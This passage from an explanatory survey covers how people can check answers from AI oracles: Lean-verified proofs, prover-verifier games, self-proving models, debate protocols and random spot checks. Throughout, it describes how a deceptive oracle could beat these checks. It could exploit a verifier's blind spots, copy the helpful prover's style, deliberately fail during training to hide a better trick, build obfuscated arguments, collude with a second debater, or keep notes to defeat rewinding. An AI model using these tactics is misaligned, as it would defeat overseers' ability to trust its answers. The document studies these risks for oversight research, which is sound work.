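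The guarantees do not apply to these simulations because the verifiers chose their own challenges and followed no scoring rule. The simulations also tested only two ways of lying, so they cannot establish soundness, which must hold against every way of lying.

### Proofs that a machine checks

A program can check far more steps than a person without getting tired. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value.

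Alpöge released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis only as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

Lean's core, called the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed with proofs that may have been written to deceive. It recommends checking them with a tool called comparator, which does not depend on the proof author's honesty. Someone the listener trusts first writes the statement to be proved in a separate file. The tool then confirms that the submitted code proves exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. It can also check the proof with several independently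 written kernels, in case one has a bug.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted it. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

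A checking program can be wrong. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), Lean's developers fixed a bug in July 2026 that could have made the kernel, which checks proofs, accept any false theorem. Using the tool comparator did not prevent this. An invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about whole numbers, had passed both Lean and a week-old version of the main outside checker. The developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug, according to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*. Using several checkers makes a false proof less likely to pass, but a determined attacker might find a different bug in each.

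### What the formal statement says

Even a perfect checker can't verify that a formal statement means what the listener intended. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. The natural numbers in the proof assistant Lean include zero, so if someone wrote the theorem in Lean and forgot to exclude zero, an oracle could "disprove" it with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The checker would correctly accept this disproof, but the disproof would not refute Fermat's theorem.

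The Riemann proof avoided this problem because the formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved that statement. A listener with a new question has to write a formal statement of it or trust the oracle's.

Checking formal statements against the original problems can fall behind, as it did after OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reported that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the statements matched the problems. Reading a statement is usually much easier than reading its proof, but someone who knows the subject has to do it for every result.

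A formal proof can also cover less than the text around it. In December 2026, OpenAI's AI-written papers disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The formal theorem establishes that at least one exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers also claim there are infinitely many, which the formal theorem doesn't cover. An oracle that wanted to mislead could present one verified result among several unverified claims and let the listener assume the check covered them all.

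### Verified but not understood

The checks on the Riemann proof show that it is correct, but not why the hypothesis is true. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and expected that distilling the ideas would take years. Mathematicians want ideas they can use on other problems, but a verified proof, like a chess tablebase, might not provide any that people can understand.

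To understand the proof, readers still need a written explanation. By 22 November, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It presents the argument in the style of classical number theory, but reduces the hypothesis to 13 further statements that it doesn't prove in full. Lean has checked Alpöge's code but not the guide's prose, so readers have to judge for themselves whether the explanation is right.

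## Can a model be trained to give arguments that are easy to check?

A proof can be correct and still be almost impossible for people to follow, like the 17 million lines of Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis. Some researchers therefore train models to write arguments that a weaker reader can check. Their main method is the prover-verifier game, in which a prover learns to argue for answers while a weaker verifier learns when to accept them.

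### The rules of the game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier earns a reward for answering correctly. The prover earns one whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that is wrong. They therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no". Ideally, the verifier learns to accept only proofs it can check itself, and the prover then has no better strategy than to send honest ones.

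Whether this happens depends on who commits to a strategy first and when the players learn the question. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game by their equilibria, the outcomes in which neither player has a reason to change strategy.

| Order of play | Number of versions | What happens in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier learns the question before choosing a strategy | 4 | It can simply choose the right answer, so it needs no method of checking |
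| The prover commits, then the verifier, then both learn the question | 1 | The prover sends messages that reveal nothing |
| Both commit at once, then learn the question | 1 | Honest proof is one possibility, but the verifier may also ignore the prover |
| The verifier commits before anyone learns the question, and the prover commits after the verifier | 2 | The prover sends honest proofs and the verifier checks them |

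When the prover commits first, it reveals nothing because the verifier will adapt to whatever it does. Suppose half of the claims are true. Meaningless messages leave the verifier 50% confident in every claim, while informative ones might leave it 90% confident in half of them and 10% confident in the rest. The average confidence is the same in both cases, but the prover's penalty is the negative logarithm of the verifier's confidence, so the penalty grows steeply as confidence falls. Informative messages would therefore raise the average penalty from 0.69 to 1.20.

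If the verifier commits to a test first, it has to allow for the prover's best reply. A verifier that accepted everything would get false claims, so it does best to choose a sound test. The prover then does best to send proofs that pass it.

In one experiment, the prover tried to convince the verifier that a plus sign hidden in a small image was blue rather than red. The verifier could look at only part of the image, so the prover told it where to look. When the plus was blue, the prover gave its location. When the plus was red, the prover pointed to the most convincing patch it could find, which the verifier learned to reject.

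A verifier can be highly accurate during training without checking anything, if it has learned to spot some quirk in the prover's messages that happens to accompany false claims. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept improving the prover. They also searched directly for the messages most likely to fool the verifier. It still accepted almost no false claims, whereas a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted all of them.

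### Training against a small verifier

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to grade-school mathematics problems, using models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The prover wrote a full solution, and the researchers checked its numerical answer against an answer key. Depending on its instructions, the same language model played either a helpful prover, which tried to write correct solutions, or a sneaky prover, which tried to write wrong ones that looked correct.

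Each round of training had three steps:

1. The verifier, a much smaller model, learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from earlier provers.
2. The prover trained against this verifier. The helpful prover earned the most for correct solutions with high scores, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions with high scores.
3. The researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's examples, including wrong ones that had fooled it. They then returned both models to their starting state and began the next round.

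In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. To test whether arguments written for this verifier were also easier for people to check, the researchers recruited 75 people and gave them 45 seconds to judge each solution. The analysis covered almost 16,000 judgments.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover solely to get the right answer. It became very good at solving the problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People judged them less accurately and more slowly than the solutions the model had written before this training.

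The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to judge from round to round. By the end, people judged them about as well as they had judged the model's original solutions, even though the model now solved substantially more problems.

Meanwhile, the sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot. An early solution to a problem about lemonade rambled about the seller's relatives. A later problem asked what two flatmates would each pay to paint 1,150 square feet, if a gallon of paint cost $50 and covered 400 square feet. The solution set out every step clearly but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates bought four gallons instead of three and paid $100 each instead of $75. People also became worse at judging sneaky solutions in later rounds, but this was a pilot with only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have been getting tired.

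The results depended on the verifier's size, measured by computing power. Training went similarly with verifiers from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's size. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, the prover learned to write nonsense. Asked the age of a girl's father, for example, it concluded that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

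### The cost of legibility

The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

Whether a legible model is worth its lower accuracy depends on how much harm mistakes do. Suppose nobody can check the more accurate model's solutions, so a listener follows all of them. Out of 100 answers, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Suppose the legible model gets only 60 right, but the listener accepts 90% of its right answers and rejects 90% of its wrong ones. The listener then follows 54 right answers and four wrong ones. The legible model is the better choice if the harm from following a wrong answer is more than about 1.6 times the benefit of following a right one.

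Using one model to find the answer and another to explain it may avoid the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them, while keeping the same answers. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained with the ordinary prover-verifier game. Part of the gap may be because that model had no chance to work out the answer before writing its proof.

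Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. They call a translator faithful if its answer matches the solver's, which is a much weaker requirement than describing how the solver reached that answer. The translator also has to keep the solver's wrong answers, so the listener still depends on the verifier to reject them.

### Passing the checker without being right

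A learned verifier will have blind spots, and a prover that trains against it may learn to exploit them instead of writing clearer arguments. Zhang and colleagues point out that a good average score can hide systematic failures in an AI checker. Language models that judge answers tend to favour some answers because of their length or position, or because the judge wrote them. A prover could exploit any of these biases.

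Kirchner and colleagues showed how this can happen by rewarding a prover only for the verifier's score, regardless of correctness, until fewer than 20% of its answers were right. Repeating the process generally produced verifiers that took longer to fool, but the ten-person pilot described above found no significant improvement in people's ability to check the solutions.

Even when trained with a sneaky prover, a verifier may learn to recognise each prover's style instead of checking the mathematics. By the end of the first round, a very small model could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones almost perfectly, using easily learned features of the text. A verifier could therefore have scored well on style alone. In the main experiment this difference faded, and by the last round the small model's accuracy was close to chance. Under another reward scheme, the two styles stayed easy to tell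 apart and the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. An anti-aligned oracle could fool a verifier that relied on style by writing like the helpful prover.

Training against the sneaky prover prepares the verifier for errors that a similar model could find with a similar amount of training. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers to test how far this protection extended. Verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size resisted every attack after the first round, for as long as the researchers tried. Those a thousandth of its size remained vulnerable until the fifth round. These tests measure how hard it is to find a wrong solution that the verifier accepts, but they don't rule out that one exists. A stronger oracle, or one that searched differently, might still find one.

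An anti-aligned oracle that recognised the training might also deliberately make clumsy mistakes in the sneaky role and save a better trick for a question that mattered. Training would reinforce the better trick if the oracle ever tried it, so the oracle would have to avoid using it during training. None of these experiments tested a prover that did this.

The method also needs an answer key, because the sneaky prover earns its reward only for answers known to be wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes prover-verifier games as optimising for legible reasoning rather than true conclusions. Kirchner's version uses the answer key to reward correct answers during training, but a listener with a new question has no key. The key also contains only the final number, so a solution that reaches it by bad reasoning counts as correct.

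### Longer conversations and worst cases

In these games the prover sends a single message. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, let the verifier ask questions, which in theory allows a weak verifier to check many more kinds of claim. They also show that Anil and colleagues' link between equilibrium and honest proof can fail unless the players' strategies are restricted.

Their remedy is to judge the players by the verifier's worst-case error instead of its average error. A verifier that is right 99.9% of the time may still accept one particular false claim every time, and a hostile prover needs only that claim to fool it. With worst-case scoring, the equilibria in which the verifier commits first again correspond to valid proof systems. This scoring is difficult to apply because developers have only a limited set of examples, which may not include the worst case.

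Hammond and Adam-Day tested several versions of the game on computer programs. GPT-4o, the prover, discussed with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the verifier, whether a program met its specification. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically introduced by changing about seven characters. Questioning one or two provers improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier that had trained alone. As a rough test for blind spots, the researchers also ran each case ten times and counted those the verifier got wrong every time. Most versions of the game reduced this number, and questioning two provers reduced it the most. But a later change to the training method made the verifier working alone much more accurate too, so some of the original advantage may have come from the training method.

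Another version aims for zero knowledge, described in the previous section. It adds a second verifier, which tries to learn more than the answer from the prover, and a simulator, which tries to imitate their conversation without the prover's help. The prover loses reward if the imitation is easy to tell from the real conversation. In a small experiment with networks of dots and lines, a larger penalty generally led the prover to reveal less. This kind of training could help a company stop others from copying its model by conversing with it.

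Hammond and Adam-Day warn that these games train a powerful prover to mislead a weaker verifier, and that this skill might carry over to manipulating people. Kirchner's experiment clearly illustrates the risk, because the helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different instructions.

### A verifier that does not learn

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, avoid learned blind spots by having people write the verifier. The researchers first prove that the verifier is sound against every possible prover, including one designed with full knowledge of how the verifier works. They then train a model to pass the verifier's checks, and call the result a self-proving model.

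Amit and colleagues trained a model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. A verifier can confirm that 6 divides both numbers and that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The model has to find the multipliers, 3 and −1, but checking them takes only simple arithmetic.

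The verifier's soundness holds for every question, but the model's ability to prove its answers is measured only on average. If the model convinces the verifier on 90% of questions, and the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most 1%, then at least 89% of the model's answers must be right. More importantly, the listener can check the particular answer in hand instead of relying on the average.

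The 1% limit applies to each attempt. If a listener let a hostile prover try again after every rejection, the prover's chance of getting a wrong answer accepted within 100 independent attempts could be as high as 63%. The listener would need to limit the number of attempts or use a stricter check.

Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train the model. It can imitate conversations that ended in acceptance, or it can practise with the verifier and earn a reward when it succeeds. They note that developers now widely use a version of the second method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. But a reward that a program can calculate is not always a sound test. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues described earlier, the programming model learned to pass simple tests with programs that failed harder ones.

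A self-proving model is therefore useful only for questions whose answers a verifier can check. The theory covers any question with a suitable interactive proof, and it also describes systems that write proofs for Lean. But it gives no way to write a sound verifier for whether a patient should have an operation.

### Beyond mathematics and code

The prover-verifier deliberation in *Trust but Verify* covers a wider range of subjects, but it involves no training. The language-model simulations in the previous section used this method, which requires the prover to divide its case into three to five claims. The table shows how often answers were right in several subjects on Humanity's Last Exam, with GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier. "Accepted" means the verifier accepted the prover's original answer.

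| Subject | Questions | Accepted answers that were right | Other answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 89 | 76.7% | 27.6% |
| Humanities and social science | 79 | 61.9% | 37.8% |
| Biology and medicine | 147 | 50.0% | 32.9% |
| Physics | 37 | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Engineering | 25 | 31.2% | 55.6% |

Acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was correct in most subjects, including some far from mathematics. But half of the accepted answers in biology and medicine were wrong, and in engineering the accepted answers were correct less often than the rest, though on only 25 questions. Every question had a known answer, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on questions of judgment.

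Comparing bare answers can work at least as well as questioning an argument. On the GPQA Diamond science test, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6's arguments and accepted its original answer to 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of those answers were right. When the researchers instead asked Sonnet 4.6 each question eight times and compared only its final answers, all eight agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. Questioning took fewer model calls, about three per question instead of eight.

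The two methods caught different mistakes. The researchers also tried a stricter form of questioning, in which the verifier had to raise at least one challenge before accepting an answer. Answers that passed both this questioning and the agreement test were right 96.3% of the time, though they covered only 54% of the questions.

These figures come from a prover defending the answer it thought best. Honest mistakes often vary between attempts, so agreement is informative, but an anti-aligned oracle could give the same false answer eight times. It could also choose false claims that exploit the verifier's weaknesses, and *Trust but Verify* acknowledges that a strategic prover can defeat the method.

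## Does a second oracle arguing the other side expose false arguments?

An anti-aligned prover can search for false claims that its checker will miss. Debate adds a second oracle that is rewarded for pointing them out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems this way in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

Two debaters see a question and each state an answer. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a lie. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks as the winner the one who said the most true and useful things.

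Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice now switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has given up defending Alaska. The debate follows a single line of dispute, so the judge hears nothing about beaches or the weather. But if both debaters always choose their strongest reply, the way the debate ends shows who was right.

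### Following a false claim to a false part

Irving and colleagues use an example about counting primes to show why lying can be hard. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes from 1 to 100, when there are 25. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 26, so at least one of them must be false. Bob picks a false count, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until one number is left.

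| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 25 | 26 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 10 | 11 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 4 | 5 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 2 | 3 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 1 | 2 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 89–90, 1 at 91 | 91 |

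The judge only has to add a few pairs of numbers and check whether 91 is prime. Since 91 is 7 × 13, Alice loses. For the numbers up to a million, about 20 rounds would be enough. If Alice had said 25 and counted every range correctly, Bob would have had no false claim to dispute.

### What the theorem promises

Irving and colleagues compare debate with the classes of problems described earlier. Without help, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle only easy questions. With one adviser who supplies certificates, the judge can settle questions in NP. With a second adviser, the judge can also settle whether there is a plan that nobody has a good objection to, and each further exchange allows harder questions. If the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, meaning those a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of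 memory. For example, the debaters can settle who wins a complicated board game by playing it, and the judge needs to know only the rules.

Shamir's interactive proofs cover the same questions with one prover, but they need a mathematical description of every step. Nobody can write one for a person's judgment that a contract clause is fair. The debate result still holds when some steps consist of asking a person or looking something up in a database. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) report in *How to Avoid Debate* that the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team considers this property essential for any such result to matter for AI safety.

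The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. In the prime game, Bob has to know which of Alice's counts is false. Counting the primes of up to 200 binary digits would take about 2^100 steps with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite, far too many for any real computer.

The judge must also correctly answer the small question at the end of the debate. People tend to reject sound arguments for conclusions they already disbelieve, and an honest debater may rely on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

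Finally, the hope that training will produce honest debaters depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. In the prime game, every false count contains a smaller false count, but Bob still has to find it. Experiments are needed to learn whether liars are at a disadvantage in arguments about medicine or policy, and the next section describes them.

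### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem from trials in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build what Barnes and Christiano called an obfuscated argument, which both debaters knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake.

An example is 2^67 − 1, which Lucas proved was not prime long before anyone found its factors. Suppose that in the meantime Alice had claimed it was prime, divided the possible factors into ranges, and said that no range contained one. Bob would have known from Lucas's proof that she was wrong about at least one range, but not which. Barnes and Christiano accept that the honest side might win this debate by explaining that factors are hard to find, but they found no similar way for the honest side to win their physics debates.

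They also give a general method from formal logic, where "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, then claims both that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these claims is false, but a debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. Alice then splits each claim again using new uncertain statements. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 small claims, exactly one of which is false.

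If Bob guesses which half to dispute at each split, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim. Checking claims at random isn't much better unless many of them are false.

| False claims among 1,024 | Chance that 20 random checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 973 |
| 10 | 18% | 264 |
| 100 | 87% | 29 |

The judge can't reject every long argument that might contain a hidden flaw, because many honest arguments are long too, and a dishonest opponent can always claim that they contain a mistake somewhere. It can be hard to tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one by checking steps, because almost all of its steps pass, while all of the honest argument's do. Barnes and Christiano found that in their honest arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a small claim to side with the honest debater, which they thought was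 probably too much to expect.

They concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws. Experts are often justifiably confident without having either kind of argument. A physicist may recognise the right approach from long experience but be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check.

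### Writing out every step

One reply is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads all of it, even if it has a million steps, and points to a mistake. The judge then checks only that step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove that an honest debater can then win with work not much greater than the length of the argument, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

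This prevents obfuscation because it leaves no large claims whose truth Bob can't determine. It assumes that Bob can predict how a person would judge each step, and that the judge decides the disputed step correctly.

People don't always give the same verdict, so in another version Alice states probabilities. In one example, she reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because she expects three quarters of people to find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, a group of people judge the study. Alice wins if close to three quarters of them find the flaw, and Bob wins otherwise.

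Small errors in such probabilities can add up over a long argument. This version therefore assumes a limit *K* on their effect. If no probability is wrong by more than one percentage point, the chance of reaching a given conclusion must change by less than *K* points. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that rate. The number of human judgments needed grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument. However, with the constants in the published protocol, a single disputed step would need tens of millions of judgments even if *K* were 1. Those constants make the proof work and are not recommendations for practice.

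A more basic limitation is that someone has to write the argument out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer by a short calculation, even though a version that people could check would be far too long to write. The debaters then have to split large claims into smaller ones again, which brings back the risk of obfuscation.

### Betting on the parts

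*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) allows this splitting but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and divides that part in turn. This repeats until a person can judge what is left. At each stage, Alice gains if Bob's new estimates show that his earlier one was wrong in the direction she said, and loses if they show it was wrong in the other direction.

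Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one part is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent with the whole claim being false. Alice can only pick a part at random. It will probably be true, so Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If she divides that part and picks at random again, his next estimate is off by about one point, so she gains very little.

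But a dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. If her argument has 100 parts that must all be true, he can say that each has a 1% chance of being false and that one is certainly false. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so she has little to gain by challenging any one of them.

An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one in which small doubts about the parts create only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most *ρε*, for some modest number *ρ*. Suppose 40 of 60 studies support a drug. Removing the majority requires reversing ten of those 40. If the ten are chosen at random, each of the 40 has a 25% chance of being reversed and the majority is certain to disappear, so *ρ* is 4. For the argument with 100 essential parts, *ρ* is 100. The first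 version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

The corrected theorem guarantees an honest Alice a minimum reward if she knows the answer to every part and her argument is stable. It also shows that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her average reward low unless she usually answers correctly, even if her arguments are unstable. Instability can therefore make the method reject true claims, but it doesn't help Alice profit from false ones.

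These guarantees may be hard to use in practice:

- The limit on Bob's computing power grows very quickly with the number of parts. Two parts put a factor of 64 into it, and ten parts put in a factor of more than a billion.
- The theorem proves that a suitable Bob exists, but the method it uses to construct him requires the right answers. Training would have to find him in some other way.
- The honest reward shrinks with every level of splitting. If *ρ* is 4 and there are five levels, the guarantee is only 1/4,096 of a point, so training could need a thousand or more debates to notice the difference.
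- The guarantee concerns averages, so an Alice who lied only on one crucial question would lose almost nothing.

Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, since one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### Checking one oracle at random

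Chen and colleagues use one oracle instead of two. They object that debate needs two systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. But a single oracle can't efficiently prove every conclusion that depends on human judgments. If changing any one of a million judgments would change the conclusion, the listener has to check them all.

They therefore consider robust conclusions, which stay the same even if a small share of the judgments change. An oracle has to misreport more than that share to make someone believe a false robust conclusion, so random checks can catch it. The oracle first commits to its answers so that it can't change them later, and proves that its conclusion follows from them. The listener then picks a few answers at random and compares them with real human judgments. Some versions work against any oracle, while a faster one assumes that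 the oracle can't break certain codes. Another version doesn't require robustness but works only when the source being consulted, such as a database, has a particular algebraic structure.

In a simpler example, an oracle claims that 40 of 60 studies support an operation and reports what each one found. If no more than half actually support it, at least ten of these reports must be false. A patient who picks 15 studies at random and has a doctor read them correctly has a 96% chance of catching at least one false report. If the oracle had claimed that only 31 studies supported the operation, one false report could be enough to create a false majority, and 15 checks would have only a 25% chance of finding it. The patient also needs a complete list of studies from another source, because these checks can't reveal any that the oracle left out.

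*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the codes with a saved copy of the oracle. After the oracle has worked out its answers, the listener saves its state, asks about one answer, restores the saved state and asks about another. The oracle can't adjust an answer to fit the other questions because it doesn't remember them. In a test with an image classifier in place of human judgment, the listener needed about 76 checks for a calculation that used the classifier up to 67 million times. The guarantee fails if the oracle can store notes somewhere that the listener doesn't restore. The listener also has to control the machine that runs the oracle, and someone using a company's chatbot doesn't.

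These proofs treat human judgments as the standard of truth. Zhang and colleagues point out that the proofs don't cover cases where a person carries out a check incorrectly.

### What changes when there is only one oracle

| Method | What the second oracle must do | Arguments it works for |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Find the best reply at every turn | Any in PSPACE, given unlimited computing power |
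| Doubly-efficient debate | Check every written step | Those short enough to write out in full |
| Prover-estimator debate | Give estimates in which the first oracle can't find errors | Stable ones |
| Single-prover protocols | Nothing, as there isn't one | Robust ones, or those that consult a source with the right structure |

Asking one oracle to argue both sides isn't enough to rely on the first three guarantees, because the opposing case must come from a system that tries to win and is able to. How capable that system must be depends on the method. In the original version of debate, a much stronger liar could defeat an honest opponent. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side can be far weaker than the liar, as long as it can check every step. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator may need more computing power than the prover.

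Irving and colleagues suggest using the same AI model for both debaters so that their abilities match. But if that model is anti-aligned, both debaters are. A zero-sum debate discourages collusion only if the debaters care about winning. Two oracles that care more about misleading the listener could agree on a false answer, or one could raise only weak objections. In doubly-efficient debate, no person takes part after training, and the first model's answer stands unless the second objects, so the two could collude by having the second accept a false answer.

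Two honest copies can fail in the same way because they share mistakes. Suppose Alice and Bob are each wrong about 10% of questions. If their mistakes were independent, Bob would share Alice's mistake on only 1% of questions. If he shared 80% of her mistakes, that figure would be 8%, and the judge would hear no objection to any of those answers.

Random checks don't depend on an opponent, so they still work if every available oracle is hostile or makes the same mistake. But the listener has to choose the checks and be able to judge each one without asking the oracles.

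## How well do judges decide after hearing no argument, one side or both?

Experiments on debate use people and language models, who don't argue or judge as perfectly as the theory assumes. Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears one adviser, and some also measure how well the judge does with no help. Hardly any include a judge who sees the adviser's answer without reasons, which is the closest match to an oracle that gives only answers.

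### Arguments about a story the judge has not read

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science fiction stories. The advisers could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine. Each question had two possible answers, and judges nearly always began by giving each close to a 50% chance of being right. In the consultancies, the experimenters chose which answer the adviser argued for. They also ran debates and consultancies with GPT-4 as the adviser.

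| Advisers | Judges right after a debate | Judges right after a consultancy | Judges right when the consultant argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 87% |

Hearing from an opponent helped judges when the advisers were skilled people but made no detectable difference with GPT-4, which was a poor liar. Judges chose correctly more often when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one (74%), perhaps because its lies were easy to spot.

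The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helped. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant; an opponent could have quoted it. Mistakes in debates came more often from carelessness. The honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of them, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

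*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as advisers and mostly the same kind of story. Language-model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and, according to Quanta Magazine, 54% without one. A judge with access to the story scored 92.5%.

### Why these comparisons favour debate

Consultancy looks weak in these experiments partly because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. An ordinary chatbot picks its own answer and is usually right more than half the time.

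Hiding the story from the judge also favours debate. Two advisers with opposite aims will quote different passages, so the judge learns more of the story. A better score therefore may not mean that the judge has become better at telling good reasoning from bad.

Kenton and colleagues addressed both problems in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used nine sets of questions. Some relied on a text hidden from the judge, while in others, such as those on mathematics and logic, the judge had the same information as the advisers. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the advice, and four language models acted as judges.

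When the experimenters assigned the answers, debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Compared with no help, debate usually improved accuracy when there was a hidden text, but letting the judge read the text worked better still. On text questions with nothing hidden, the results depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse after a debate than alone.
- GPT-3.5 did better.
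- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, did worse.

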